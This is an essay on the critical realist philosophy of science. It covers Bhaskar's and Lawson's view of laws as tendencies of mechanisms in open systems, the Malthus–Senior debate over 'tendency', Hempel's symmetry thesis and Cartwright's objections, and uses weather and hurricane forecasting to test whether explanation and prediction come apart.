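# Mechanisms, tendencies and prediction in open systems: the critical realist account

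## What critical realists say about mechanisms and prediction

Critical realism is a philosophy of science that the British philosopher Roy Bhaskar began in 1975 and the Cambridge economist Tony Lawson later brought into economics. Critical realists hold that scientific laws describe mechanisms, such as gravity or a training process, which are the ways things or structures work to produce events. Outside the laboratory, they say, a mechanism produces only a tendency, which other mechanisms can weaken, cancel or reverse. If they are right, a person may understand very well why something happened without having had a good way to predict it. Economists were already arguing over the word "tendency" in a debate about population nearly a century and a half before Bhaskar.

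### Malthus and the word "tendency"

Thomas Robert Malthus, an English clergyman and economist, argued from 1798 onward that population tends to increase faster than food. In the United States, population had doubled about every twenty-five years. Nassau Senior calculated in *Two Lectures on Population* that at this rate England's twelve million people would become more than twelve million million in five centuries, because twenty doublings multiply a population by 2²⁰, or a little over a million. No population had grown that much, so something must have been holding numbers down. Malthus divided the possible checks into preventive ones, which reduce births (chiefly late marriage or none), and positive ones, which increase deaths (famine, disease, war).

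Senior, who held Oxford's first chair of political economy and gave these lectures in 1828, accepted Malthus's arithmetic but disagreed about what to expect. England's population had trebled or quadrupled since the centuries of recurring famine, and famine had disappeared. Senior thought even Ireland suffered less from want with eight million people than when only a few clans of hunters and fishers lived there. Senior concluded that under wise institutions food tends to increase faster than population, the reverse of Malthus's proposition.

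In March 1829 Senior sent Malthus the lectures with a letter that half withdrew the criticism. Senior wrote that he had been "misled by your use of the word" tendency, and had taken Malthus to mean that population outgrowing food was the more likely outcome. Malthus replied that he meant population was "always ready, and inclined, to increase faster than food" if the checks on it were removed. The proposition would still hold if food grew faster than population for a time, because the pressure can ease temporarily while the tendency remains. As evidence, Malthus pointed out that population grew faster than usual when a check gave way, as after a plague or an improvement in farming.

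Senior and Malthus still disagreed about the facts. Senior held that if each country is compared with itself at intervals of two or three hundred years, food has grown faster than population more often than not. He likened progress to the snail in the children's puzzle that climbs four feet a day and slips back three. Malthus answered with English wages measured in wheat. A labourer earned nearly two pecks a day (a peck is about nine litres) in the decades around 1500, less than three quarters of a peck by the end of the sixteenth century, about a full peck between 1720 and 1750, and rather less after that. Malthus concluded from such swings that no one can say whether food or population is likely to grow faster without knowing the condition in which the people are living. The same mechanism can therefore lead to opposite forecasts in different countries. Food will probably gain on population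 where people live miserably on land that could feed many more, as they improve their ways, but population will probably gain on food where people are unusually well supplied.

By the end of the month Malthus had agreed that the evils of population pressure would probably lessen as education spread. Senior closed the correspondence by remarking that few controversies had ever ended in agreement.

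Richard Whately, Senior's successor in the Oxford chair, diagnosed the confusion in the ninth lecture of his *Introductory Lectures on Political Economy*. The book published a course he gave in 1831, but the ninth lecture first appeared in the second edition, in November 1832. Senior later quoted it at length in *Political Economy*. Whately wrote that by a tendency towards a result, people sometimes mean "the existence of a cause which, operating unimpeded, would produce that result", and sometimes mean that the result "may be expected to take place". In the first sense, the earth has a tendency to fly off at a tangent, and a standing man has a tendency to fall over. In the second, the earth has a tendency to stay in its orbit, and the man has a tendency to stay on his feet. The gloomy argument about population relies on both meanings. Its first premise, that population has a tendency to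 outgrow food, is true if "tendency" means a cause at work. Its second, that what has a tendency to happen is to be expected, is true only if the word means a forecast. It therefore doesn't follow that we should expect population to outgrow food. Critical realists use "tendency" for the cause at work, whether or not its usual result appears, and the other meaning is best called a tendency as forecast.

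Senior thought the slip did practical harm. In his view, readers who knew little economics took the statement that population tends to outgrow food to mean that it would. They therefore dismissed emigration or the repeal of the Corn Laws (the duties on imported grain) as useless, since population growth would soon cancel any gain.

Malthus's forecast did badly in Britain. The Spectator's *Professor Rickards on Population and Capital*, an 1854 review of lectures by a later Oxford professor, George Rickards, reported that Great Britain's population grew from 10.9 million in 1801 to 21.7 million in 1851, while wheaten bread replaced oats and rye. Rickards also claimed that home produce had grown faster than population, but the wheat figures only weakly support this. Home-grown wheat fed about 11.2 million people a year in 1801–1810 and 17.0 million in the 1840s, a rise of only about half, though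 Rickards believed the estimate too cautious. Malthus was closer to the truth in doubting that Britain's population could keep growing at its 1800–1820 pace, which would have multiplied it by sixteen in two hundred years. It grew less than fivefold, from about 14 million in 1821 to about 65 million two centuries later. But Malthus had also suspected that the slowdown would bring lower wages in grain and more hardship in raising a family, and living standards instead rose greatly.

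Ireland, by contrast, suffered famine in the 1840s, yet the 1854 edition of Senior's *Political Economy* still carried the sentence about the country suffering less from want with its eight million people. Rickards blamed Ireland's distress on bad institutions. The reviewer in The Spectator saw it as a striking example of population pressing on food, and held that the favourable English statistics did not refute Malthus's law. The dispute could have continued indefinitely, because one side could attribute any famine to unwise institutions and the other could say that checks were hiding the tendency during any run of good harvests. Anyone who claims that a tendency exists should explain what would count as evidence against it, and Malthus's remark about population starting forward when a check gives way is at least the beginning of an answer.

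John Stuart Mill turned the cause-at-work meaning into a general doctrine. He argued in *A System of Logic* that one should state a causal law as a tendency, without specifying the actual result, because causes act together and their effects mix. He took this approach in *The Principles of Political Economy* to David Ricardo's conclusion that long-run wages follow the price of food. Mill called this "true hypothetically", assuming a fixed minimum standard of living that labourers will accept, but pointed out that the minimum can change. More expensive food may lead labourers to have fewer children until wages recover, or it may permanently lower the standard of living they accept, which Mill feared was the more common outcome. He still thought prediction was possible, and wrote in the *Logic* that once people know both the causes that have carried society forward and the causes that have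 checked them, they may predict the future "with reasonable foresight". Mill thought one could work out a forecast by combining laws of tendency, and that the usual difficulty was that some of these laws were missing.

### Laws as regularities, and the symmetry thesis

Critical realists oppose a view of laws that goes back to David Hume. On this view, a law is an event regularity, meaning that events of one kind are followed by events of another kind, either always or with some fixed frequency. The philosopher of science Carl Hempel built the best-known modern theory of explanation on this idea. One of his examples, from 1942, is a car radiator that cracks overnight. To explain the crack, one deduces it from the conditions (the radiator was full of water, the cap was tight, the night was well below freezing) and the laws about how water behaves when it freezes.

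Anyone who had the same list the evening before could have deduced the crack in advance. On Hempel's view, explanation and prediction therefore have the same logical form and differ only in whether the event has already happened when someone makes the argument. Philosophers call this the symmetry thesis. Hempel later left open whether a good prediction always explains. Small white spots inside a child's cheeks, for example, predict measles without explaining it. But he continued to defend the claim that a good explanation could always have served as a prediction. Critical realists deny this claim. If Hempel is right about it, an economist who could not have forecast a slump, even with all the facts now cited to explain it, has not yet explained it.

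### Bhaskar, Lawson and the alternative

Bhaskar (1944–2014) trained in economics at Oxford before turning to philosophy. His book *A Realist Theory of Science* began critical realism in 1975, before the movement had its name. According to Fleetwood's *The Critical Realist Conception of Open and Closed Systems*, Bhaskar set out to criticise positivism, above all the doctrine that causal laws are regularities among events. He based his objection on laboratory practice, where scientists have to work to produce the regularities that the doctrine equates with laws.

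Bhaskar's alternative separates mechanisms, events and experiences. A mechanism can be at work without its usual event occurring, and an event can occur without anyone noticing. Gravity acts on the standing man even though he does not fall, and this is so whether or not anyone is watching. In Malthus's case the mechanism is the human propensity and power to marry and multiply. The events are births, bad harvests and migrations, and the experiences include reading a parish register or a table of wheat wages. On this view, a law describes how the mechanism works but does not guarantee which events will occur, still less what anyone will find in the records.

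This is close to Whately's cause "operating unimpeded", but Whately's wording describes what would happen without the obstacles, whereas Bhaskar meant that the mechanism is working now, with the obstacles in place. It affects the outcome even when the outcome looks nothing like its usual result. For example, the standing man's leg muscles are tense because gravity is pulling on him.

Lawson set out to do for economics what Bhaskar had done for the philosophy of natural science, most fully in *Economics and Reality* (1997). Few economists can run experiments on an economy, but in Lawson's account they use models as physicists use experimental apparatus, to create a small world in which a regularity holds. If the social world has few such regularities, these models misdescribe it from the start, and Fleetwood goes further, saying that the error cannot be corrected later. Critics answer that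 economists may learn a good deal by treating an open world as if it were closed, as long as they remember that the closure is an assumption.

Bhaskar argued that social scientists never find their objects in closed conditions. He concluded, going further than Mill would have, that they must judge their theories by how well they explain and cannot test them by how well they forecast.

### Open and closed systems

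This argument depends on the terms "open" and "closed", which critical realists use in an unusual way. Fleetwood defines them by event regularities alone. A closed system is a part of the world in which a regularity of the form "whenever x, then y" holds, and an open system is one in which no such regularity holds. The regularity may be strict, as in Ohm's law for electric circuits, or statistical, so that y follows x on average or with a certain probability.

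The statistical case takes in most of applied economics. A standard equation for the supply of labour is

h = β₀ + β₁w + ε

where h is the number of hours people work, w is the wage, β₀ and β₁ are fixed numbers that the economist estimates from data, and ε is an error term for everything else. The error term lets individual cases stray from the line. It does not change the form of the claim, which is that whenever the wage is at a given level, hours will on average be at a corresponding level. For Fleetwood an economist who writes this equation has therefore described a closed system, random error and all. Rough patterns of the kind "when wages rise, people sometimes but not always work more", which Lawson calls demi-regularities, belong to open systems.

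Critical realists use "open" and "closed" differently from physicists and systems theorists. In thermodynamics, a closed system exchanges no matter with its surroundings, and systems theorists call a system open when things flow across its boundary. A pan of water without a lid is open in the physicist's sense because steam escapes. But at sea level the water boils at about 100 °C every time, so a critical realist would call the pan closed with respect to that regularity. Fleetwood says explicitly that the critical realist conception is not about systems at all.

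Critical realists define an open system as one that lacks regularities, so it is close to true by definition that nobody can forecast such a system by extending a regularity. The substantive claim is that most of the social world is open, which Fleetwood grants is an empirical question. There is less evidence for this claim than its importance would suggest. Fleetwood cites work that casts doubt on labour supply and demand curves, and otherwise asks critics to produce a social regularity that holds beyond a limited time and place. That is a fair challenge, but it is odd to leave the burden of proof with critics when nobody has surveyed the candidate regularities.

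Fleetwood accepts, following Lawson, that a statistical regularity may appear in society and last for a while. Forecasters rarely need it to last longer than that. Someone forecasting next quarter's unemployment can use a relation that will fail in ten years, provided it holds for the next three months. So a person could accept everything critical realists say about the long run and still make short-term forecasts. The dispute would then be about how to tell beforehand that a regularity is about to fail, and knowledge of the underlying mechanisms ought to help with that.

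### Raising a chance without making the outcome likely

A small calculation separates causing an outcome from making it likely. Suppose that 2% of people develop a certain illness, and that among people exposed to some chemical the figure is 10%. Take two groups of 1,000, alike in every respect except the exposure:

| | Fall ill | Stay well |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people not exposed | 20 | 980 |
| 1,000 people exposed | 100 | 900 |

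The chemical multiplies the risk of illness by five, but nine in ten exposed people stay well, so the best guess about any exposed person is that they will stay well.

Without the exposure, about 20 of the exposed thousand would have fallen ill, so at least 80 of the 100 patients fell ill because of the chemical. A doctor who tells one of these patients "it was probably the exposure" gives a good explanation, and will be right at least four times in five. A year earlier, with the same knowledge of the chemical, the same doctor would have told the patient not to expect the illness. This is a problem for Hempel's account, which requires the explaining facts in statistical cases to make the event highly probable, because the exposure made the illness only 10% probable.

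For critical realists, the chemical's tendency is its action on the body's cells, rather than the rise in the outcome's probability from 2% to 10%. Stable frequencies of 2% and 10% are a statistical regularity, so the example describes a closed system in Fleetwood's sense. In an open system, the 10% might be 4% in the next town and 30% in the next decade as diets, medicines and other exposures changed, while the chemical went on acting on cells in the same way. Similarly, gravity pulls just as strongly on the standing man even though he has almost no chance of falling in the next minute.

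The drawback of this account is that a tendency, in the critical realist's sense, comes without a number, whereas even a shaky probability gives a decision-maker a number to work with. A person can know for certain that a tendency exists and still have no idea whether to plan for its result. Malthus's letter suggests that such a person would also need to know the present condition of the thing in question, the checks now acting on it, and some reason to think those checks will hold or give way. Sometimes people can find these things out. So in each case, whether it concerns the weather, the rate of profit, a new road or the training of an AI system, we need to ask what knowledge of the mechanism allows anyone to say about the future, and how much of any forecast rests on knowledge of something else.

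## The laboratory experiment and the argument for tendencies

Bhaskar's main argument for tendencies begins with the laboratory experiment. As he told Buch-Hansen (2005) in *Critical realism in the social sciences*, he wanted to argue from something his opponents already valued. Western theorists of knowledge had revered experience since the early seventeenth century, and when pressed, most of them said they meant proper scientific experience, that is, experiments. But Bhaskar found that very few had examined what is special about an experiment.

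### From the laboratory to the world outside

One of Bhaskar's examples is Ohm's law, according to which the current through a wire doubles when the voltage across it doubles, provided the resistance stays the same. To test this, an experimenter has to wire up a circuit and drive a current through it, and also has to hold the resistance steady and keep stray magnetic fields away. In *A Realist Theory of Science* Bhaskar described these as the two jobs of any experimenter: setting the mechanism going and preventing anything from interfering with it. When the experimenter does both well, the readings fall on a straight line every time. The argument then runs as follows:

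1. Experimenters produce the regularity, since the readings would not fall on a straight line without their work.
2. They do not produce the law.
3. Scientists and engineers use the law to explain events outside the laboratory, where the regularity often fails.
4. The law must therefore describe something that goes on existing and acting where there is no regularity. This something is a mechanism, and the law describes its tendency.

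Bhaskar thought that anyone who identifies laws with regularities would have to say that experimenters make the laws of nature. They would also have to say that careless people break those laws, because a "reasonably intelligent schoolboy or moderately clumsy research worker" can ruin the best-designed experiment. He found both ideas absurd.

Engineers use Ohm's law, together with other laws, to work out why an electric motor burned out. They do so even though the current in a running motor is not proportional to the applied voltage, because the windings warm up and the spinning coil generates a voltage of its own. Using the law this way would make no sense if it held only in the laboratory.

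McWherter (2012), in *Reconstructing Bhaskar’s Transcendental Analysis of Experimental Activity*, rebuilds the argument from passages scattered over several of Bhaskar's books. McWherter starts from four assumptions: experiments are an intelligible and important part of science, experimenters produce the sequences of events they observe, these sequences are regular, and scientists learn about causal laws from them. McWherter concludes that the world outside the laboratory is largely open, that laws are not regularities, and that laws are the tendencies of mechanisms that exist whether or not anyone studies them.

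Philosophers call this a transcendental argument. It has the form "only if Q, then P; but P; therefore Q", where P is something everyone accepts (here, that experiments make sense) and Q is the disputed claim. The logic is trivial, so the hard part is showing that only Q could account for P.

The political theorist Alex Callinicos objected that Bhaskar started from a contentious interpretation of what experimenters do, which arguably took the difference between open and closed systems for granted. McWherter's version of the argument largely avoids this problem because its starting assumptions are close to platitudes. But those assumptions alone can't establish that the world outside the laboratory is mostly open.

 

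McWherter reasons that scientists would have no need to produce a regularity if they could observe it elsewhere. But they may have other reasons for producing it. In 1911 the Dutch physicist Heike Kamerlingh Onnes cooled mercury to about −269 °C and found that its electrical resistance vanished. He needed a laboratory because nothing on Earth gets that cold naturally, not because very cold mercury behaves irregularly elsewhere. Researchers therefore have to find out case by case how much of the world is open.

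A follower of Hume can also resist the claim that experimenters would be making laws. A regularity in Hume's sense covers every case, past and future, and someone who drops one more stone does not make it true that stones fall. The motor is harder for the Humean to explain, because "Whenever the voltage doubles, the current doubles" is false of motors. Adding "if nothing interferes" makes the statement true, but it then no longer covers the motor, so the engineer is not justified in using it there. A Humean could look for a more complicated regularity that also accounts for the heat and the spinning coil. This sometimes works in physics, but nobody has found such a regularity for most of what happens in a society.

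### The conditions for a stable regularity

Bhaskar also worked out the conditions needed for a regularity to be stable. These closure conditions concern a system's surroundings, its parts, and how the parts combine.

Influences from the surroundings must be either absent or constant. A pendulum clock keeps good time on a wall but not aboard a rolling ship. Gravity acts on the clock in both places, but on the wall nothing disturbs the swing, so the clockmaker needs to allow for gravity only once.

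The parts must have no inner structure that affects the outcome, or one that stays the same. A torch lights whenever someone presses the switch, until the battery runs down. After that, pressing the switch no longer lights it, even though nothing around the torch has changed. People constantly violate this condition because they remember things, so a joke that made them laugh on Monday may not make them laugh on Tuesday.

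The behaviour of the whole must also follow from the behaviour of the parts by a fixed rule, the simplest being addition. Two bags of shopping together weigh the sum of their separate weights. The noise at a party does not add up this way, because everyone talks louder to be heard as more guests arrive. A more complicated fixed rule would still give a regularity, but the rule for parties changes with the room, the music and the amount of drink.

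The solar system comes close to meeting all these conditions without any experimenter's help. Other stars are too far away to disturb it much, the planets change little in ways that affect their orbits, and gravitational forces add together. This is why astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead. Elsewhere, a forecaster can use the conditions as a checklist. For example, someone who relies on a regularity in ticket sales can ask whether a competitor is about to open, whether customers are learning to wait for discounts, and whether crowds have grown large enough to put other customers off.

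### What "other things being equal" limits

Economists and many other scientists qualify their laws with *ceteris paribus*, Latin for "other things being equal". Suppose a shopkeeper raises the price of umbrellas but sells more of them than the week before because it rains much more. Other things being equal, a higher price reduces sales, but in this case the weather changed too.

The shopkeeper could not have predicted the week's sales from the price rise alone. The sales also do not refute the claim about prices, because the rain may have outweighed the effect of the price rise. Bhaskar accepted that we can predict from a law alone, or test it by a failed prediction, only where other things really are equal or where we can allow for the differences.

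But Bhaskar denied that the law stops applying when it rains. The higher price put customers off all week, which helps to explain why the shop sold 60 umbrellas rather than the 80 it might have sold at the old price. In his view, the qualifier restricts what people can do with the law, not where the mechanism is at work. If the law were only a regularity that holds when other things are equal, it would not apply to a rainy week, and the shopkeeper could not use it to explain anything about that week.

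This freedom is easy to abuse, as in the dispute over Malthus, where each side could blame unwelcome evidence on some interference. In a laboratory, researchers can remove the interference and look again. The shopkeeper can't stop the rain, but can check that it did rain, compare sales in dry weeks before and after the price rise, and look at a nearby shop that kept its old price. Someone who names no interfering cause, or names one that nobody can check, has not explained why the usual result failed to appear.

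### What it takes to have a tendency

Late in *A Realist Theory of Science*, Bhaskar defined a stronger sense of tendency with three requirements. The thing must have the power to act in a certain way. Lasting conditions, mainly within the thing itself, must dispose it to act that way. And it must do so in suitable circumstances unless something prevents it. Most adults have the power to steal, for example, but only a kleptomaniac also has a lasting disposition to do it. Even then, a store detective can prevent the theft.

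Andrew Collier, who wrote an introduction to Bhaskar's philosophy, argued that the distinction between this stronger sense and the plain one (a power that can be at work without its usual result) fails, and McWherter agrees. A forecaster still has reason to distinguish power from disposition, because knowing that a person is a kleptomaniac gives some reason to expect a theft, while knowing only that the person could steal gives hardly any. The forecaster would also want to know whether a detective might prevent the theft.

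Bhaskar also held that a tendency can exist without being at work. A match in its box has a tendency to light, but that tendency begins to work only when someone strikes the match.

### The falling leaf

With Galileo's law of fall, we can calculate the effect of interference. All bodies in free fall near the Earth's surface gain speed at the same rate, whatever their weight. The philosopher of science Alan Chalmers pointed out that autumn leaves hardly ever fall like this, an example that McWherter takes up. If the law described a regularity in how things fall, leaves would refute it.

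In a vacuum, the distance a body falls from rest in time t is

d = ½gt²

where g, the acceleration due to gravity, is about 9.8 metres per second per second. Every body therefore falls 4.9 metres in the first second. Now take a flat leaf that weighs 1 gram, has an area of 50 square centimetres, and falls face down through still air. Gravity pulls on it with a force of mg, or about 0.0098 newtons, exactly as in a vacuum. The air pushes back with a drag force of

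D = ½ρCAv²

where ρ is the density of the air (1.2 kilograms per cubic metre), C is a drag coefficient that depends on shape (about 1 for a flat leaf), A is the area and v is the speed. Because drag grows with the square of the speed, it soon equals the pull of gravity. The leaf then stops speeding up and settles at

v = √(2mg / ρCA) ≈ 1.8 metres per second.

It gets within 1% of this speed in about half a second. If someone crumples the same leaf into a ball with a cross-section of 5 square centimetres and a drag coefficient of 0.5, it falls much more as it would in a vacuum:

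| | Pull of gravity | Distance in first second | Settling speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf in a vacuum | 0.0098 N | 4.9 m | none |
| Crumpled leaf in still air | 0.0098 N | 4.0 m | 8.1 m/s |
| Flat leaf in still air | 0.0098 N | 1.6 m | 1.8 m/s |

The pull of gravity is the same in every row, as Bhaskar's account requires, while the results differ by a factor of three. But a system's openness alone does not prevent prediction, because physicists can calculate these results in advance. They know the other mechanism, its strength at each speed, and the rule for combining the two, which is to subtract one force from the other.

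A critical realist might reply that still air is a closed system too, because leaves of this shape always settle at 1.8 metres per second in it. This is true, but the calculation did not depend on anyone having observed that regularity. The same method works in a wind that never repeats, provided someone has measured it.

In practice nobody measures every gust. A leaf that falls flat from a height of 10 metres takes about 5.7 seconds to land, and a steady breeze of 3 metres per second carries it about 17 metres sideways. If we know only that the breeze is between 2 and 4 metres per second, the leaf could land anywhere from 11 to 23 metres away. Real leaves also flutter and tumble, so tiny differences at the start can grow into large differences in the path. The forecast gets worse because we know too little about the wind and the leaf's starting position, although our knowledge of gravity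 hasn't changed.

Economists may know that a tax cut encourages spending and that a banking scare discourages it, but they usually have no rule for working out the combined effect that is as dependable as adding the forces on a leaf. Bhaskar drew stronger conclusions about prediction in open systems, and the weather is a good test of them.

### Doubts about the argument's validity

Duindam's *Bhaskar contra Kant* quotes the philosopher Stephen Clarke's restatement of Bhaskar's argument, which has two premises. The first is that we find it intelligible to apply explanations from the laboratory to the world outside. The second is that we could not find this intelligible unless causal powers existed and universal laws governed them. The conclusion is that such powers and laws exist.

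Put this way, the argument is open to an objection that Barry Stroud raised in 1968 against transcendental arguments in general. The premises may show only that scientists must believe in causal powers for their work to make sense to them, not that those powers exist. The second premise also requires Bhaskar to rule out every alternative, such as accepting causal powers but rejecting universal laws.

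McWherter replies that critics must either reject one of the starting assumptions or find a fault in the reasoning. That is fair, but critics see a fault in the claim that only mechanisms could make sense of experiments. Callinicos suggested dropping the transcendental argument and offering Bhaskar's view simply as a picture of the world that the sciences reveal. This seems better. Engineers apply laboratory results to motors and bridges with great success, and the persistence of mechanisms outside the laboratory explains that success well, even if other explanations are possible.

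Duindam objects to the way Bhaskar used the argument against Immanuel Kant. Kant held that we know things only as they appear to minds like ours, and that our minds supply part of the order we find in them. Bhaskar argued that if minds imposed this order, all experience would be ordered already, and nobody would need to extend explanations from the laboratory to the world outside it. Duindam answers that this doesn't follow, because a Kantian who believes that events have causes must still find out what those causes are. For example, someone might start by thinking that sparks and wood cause fire, then learn by experiment that the wood has to be dry.

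Francis Roberts, a former student of Bhaskar who helped compile the index of *A Realist Theory of Science*, replied that Duindam had misunderstood open systems. According to Roberts, Bhaskar thought experience was ordered in open systems too, though without the regular sequences found in closed systems. Roberts describes Bhaskar's view correctly, but his reply does not save the argument against Kant, because a Kantian can accept all of it.

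Duindam (2018), in *Why critical realists ought to be transcendental idealists*, concluded that critical realists should adopt Kant's position if they want to keep their other commitments. Duindam and McWherter then exchanged replies. The dispute has very little effect on forecasting, because Kantians and critical realists agree that gravity pulls on the leaf outside the laboratory and would calculate its speed in the same way.

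Chalmers was more sympathetic. In *Is Bhaskar's Realism Realistic?* (1988), he called Bhaskar's account of laws the best available, but did not think Bhaskar could establish it as conclusively as he claimed. Chalmers later pointed out in a textbook that some important laws, such as the conservation of energy, do not describe the powers of particular things. Such laws can support very reliable predictions without knowledge of the mechanism. For example, an engineer can use the conservation of energy to predict that a proposed perpetual motion machine will fail. Bhaskar could accept this example because, as Spurrett reports in *Fundamental Laws and the Completeness of Physics*, he held that such laws restrict what can happen without determining what will happen.

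### Cartwright and the reach of laws

The philosopher of science Nancy Cartwright agrees with much of Bhaskar's account but doubts that laws hold everywhere. In *Do the Laws of Physics State the Facts?* and the essay before it in *How the Laws of Physics Lie* (1983), she argued that laws qualified by "other things being equal" are false if we read them as literal descriptions of what happens. Two electrically charged bodies, for instance, do not move as they would under gravitation alone. We can make the law of gravitation true by restricting it to bodies on which no other force acts, but it then explains very little, since most bodies are subject to several forces.

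Cartwright later argued that things have capacities, which they carry from one situation to another. Aspirin, for example, has the capacity to relieve headaches, even though it does not always do so. A capacity is very close to a tendency in Bhaskar's sense. Laws are more exact than capacities, and Cartwright thinks we have good evidence for them only where scientists have built models that work. She told Walmsley in *How the laws of physics still lie* that extending them further is "a kind of leap of faith". In a 1994 essay she described the world as a patchwork of "tens of thousands of patches, cut up in no particularly logical way".

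Cartwright took one of her examples, a banknote blown about a city square by the wind, from the Viennese philosopher Otto Neurath. Physicists have a good model of a coin dropped in the same square, but she argued that mechanics has no such model for the banknote, so we have no good reason to think that its laws determine where the note will land. Bhaskar would say that gravity and air resistance act on the note just as they act on the coin, and that its path is hard to predict because many other influences affect it too. Physicists have since used the equations of fluid flow to calculate how a falling card flutters and tumbles, which extends the range of the models, but not to a banknote in a gusty square.

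Spurrett defends a moderate form of the view that fundamental laws hold everywhere, drawing on Bhaskar's point that the value of experiments depends on whether knowledge gained in unusual, controlled conditions can be general. Spurrett also argues that disorder among events does not prove that the underlying laws are disorderly. In the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, each square on a grid is either on or off, and a single rule about its neighbours determines whether it will be on at the next step. The rule holds at every square, yet it produces shapes that move, collide and break up in such varied ways that enthusiasts can argue about how to classify them. The example shows only that irregular events are compatible with universal laws, and Spurrett admits that the case against Cartwright is not decisive.

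Bhaskar and Cartwright would make the same forecast for the leaf in still air, but they differ over what to expect when someone applies a law where nobody has yet checked it. A follower of Bhaskar will assume that the mechanism is at work there and, if the usual result does not appear, will look for whatever is counteracting it. A follower of Cartwright will also consider that the law may not hold there. Cartwright's caution is safer for a forecaster, because one can always blame a failed forecast on an unseen counteracting mechanism.

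## Weather forecasting and the gap between explaining and predicting

Bhaskar used the weather as his example of events that people can explain but not reliably forecast. In *A Realist Theory of Science* he pointed out that we have little confidence in weather forecasts but much more in meteorologists' explanations afterwards. This was fair in 1975. According to *Weather Forecasts get Better and Better* (2020), a post on the mathematics blog ThatsMaths, forecasts for more than one day ahead were of doubtful use fifty years earlier. Forecasts have improved so much since then that we can now use the weather to test Bhaskar's argument in a way he could not.

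### Explaining a storm afterwards

Bhaskar set out four steps for explaining an event in an open system. They are easiest to follow in a real case, such as the flood Hurricane Sandy caused in lower Manhattan on the evening of 29 October 2012.

1. Resolve the event into its components. Sandy turned west towards the coast, whereas most hurricanes that far north head out over the Atlantic. Its winds then drove the sea into New York Harbor, where the tide was already high.
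2. Redescribe the components in the terms of a theory. Hurricanes drift with the large air currents around them, so "Sandy turned west" becomes "the surrounding air carried Sandy west". The rise of the sea becomes the drag of the wind on shallow water in the corner between New Jersey and Long Island.
3. Reason back from each component to the causes that could have produced it. Philosophers call this retrodiction. A high-pressure system to the north-east could have blocked Sandy's way out to sea, and a trough of low pressure arriving from the west could have swung the storm round. Wind and tide could have raised the harbour, but so could heavy rain running down the rivers.
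4. Eliminate the causes that were not at work. The city had only a couple of centimetres of rain, so the rivers were not to blame. Weather maps show both the high and the trough, so the explanation of the turn keeps both.

Retrodiction can be safe even when the matching prediction is not. Suppose that hurricanes off the Carolinas turn west one time in five when a high blocks their way out to sea, and never otherwise. A forecaster who sees the block should still predict no turn, because the odds are four to one against it. Someone who has seen the turn can be certain that there was a block.

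### Why a good explanation may come too late

Bhaskar gave several reasons why a complete explanation of an event might not have let anyone predict it. One is that most events involve more than one science. To explain the Manhattan flood, we need meteorology for the storm's track, oceanography for the surge, astronomy for the tide, and engineering for the subway tunnels that filled with water. No single theory covers how these combine. This makes prediction harder, but people often manage it. Flood forecasters, for example, routinely add a surge forecast to a tide table.

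Bhaskar's stronger point is that some of the relevant facts come to light only after the event. Sandy's surge peaked at the tip of Manhattan close to high tide. If it had arrived six hours earlier or later, the water would have been about a metre and a half lower. Anyone explaining the flood afterwards knows what hour the surge arrived, which nobody knew a week before.

The remaining reason is that a forecaster could have deduced the flood in advance only by knowing that the closure conditions would hold, so that nothing unexpected would divert or weaken the storm. Nobody can be sure of that beforehand, but someone explaining the flood afterwards doesn't need to be, because it has already happened.

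Hempel could have accepted all of this, because the symmetry thesis is about what follows from a full list of the relevant facts, and the logic is the same even though nobody had the list in time. Bhaskar's best answer is that an explanation can leave out facts that a prediction has to take into account. Someone who explains Sandy's turn by the high and the trough does not have to list everything else that acted on the storm, since the turn itself shows that nothing else prevented it, but predicting the turn requires allowing for every influence strong enough to prevent it. Hempel called an explanation with gaps of this kind a mere "explanation sketch". But scientists have only sketches for most events outside the laboratory, and a sketch can be right about why something happened while being far too incomplete to forecast it.

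Bhaskar also conceded that crude rules of thumb may predict better than laws. A farmer who expects tomorrow's weather to be like today's will often be right without knowing anything about the atmosphere. Bhaskar took this as further evidence that predicting something is different from understanding it.

### The strong claim and the weak claim

Bhaskar makes two claims about prediction and does not always distinguish them. The weak claim is that nobody can deduce a future event with certainty in an open system. He makes it in the second chapter of *A Realist Theory of Science*, where he argues that we can deduce an event from a law and a set of conditions only if the system is closed. The strong claim is that nobody can make useful predictions in an open system. He comes close to it in the same chapter, when he contrasts our poor weather forecasts with our good explanations and calls the asymmetry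 between the two "radical".

Bhaskar also needs the strong claim to conclude, as he does in *The Possibility of Naturalism* (1979), that social scientists must judge their theories only by how well they explain. This conclusion doesn't follow from the weak claim. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on each of a hundred days and it rains on about seventy, the forecasts have passed a test, although none was certain. Forecasts would be useless as tests only if open systems allowed no forecasts worth having. Bhaskar's remark about rules of thumb suggests that he did not quite believe this.

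Bhaskar later softened his position, a change that the critical realist political scientist Heikki Patomäki traces in *Praxis, Politics and the Future*. By 1986 Bhaskar was calling the asymmetry "categorial", meaning that the past and the future are different kinds of thing because the future is not yet settled. He said that well-grounded explanations of future events are rare, because we don't know which of "a myriad of possible sets of circumstances" will come about. Patomäki points out that this means they are possible in principle. He also cites the Finnish sociologist Pertti Töttö, who argued that almost every system, including the solar system, lies somewhere between fully open and fully closed.

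Jon Elster, a Norwegian social theorist who was not a critical realist, reached a similar view for a different reason. In *A Plea for Mechanisms* (1998) he described mechanisms as common, recognisable causal patterns that are triggered under conditions we mostly don't know, or that have results we can't determine. He concluded that they let us explain but not predict. For instance, some children of alcoholics become heavy drinkers and others never touch alcohol. Once we know how a child turned out, we can attribute the drinking to imitation or the abstinence to revulsion, but we could not have said beforehand which would prevail. For Elster, prediction fails because we don't know what triggers a mechanism, so it would improve if psychologists discovered the triggers. His view also makes explanation look too easy. If we have a mechanism for either outcome, we need further evidence, such as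 how the child felt about the parent's drinking, before we can claim to have explained what happened.

### Fifty years of forecasts

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) was established in November 1975, the year Bhaskar's book was published, and began issuing regular forecasts in August 1979. ThatsMaths reports that a seven-day forecast in 2020 was about as good as a three-day forecast in 1980, a gain of one day per decade. ECMWF slides show the same pace more recently, with the seven-day forecast of 2020 matching the five-day forecast of 2000.

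Hurricane forecasts have also improved greatly. The National Hurricane Center's *Average NHC Atlantic Track Forecast Errors* gives the average error in the US agency's forecasts of storm position for each year since 1970. In 1975 the average error was 217 km for one day ahead, 476 km for two days and 745 km for three, the longest forecast the center then made. In 2025 the average error for five days ahead was 300 km, according to Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues' *Forecast Verification Report* (2026). The five-day forecast is now more accurate than the two-day forecast was when Bhaskar wrote. If anything, this comparison understates the gain, because the 1975 figures leave out tropical depressions, the weakest storms, whose tracks are harder to forecast.

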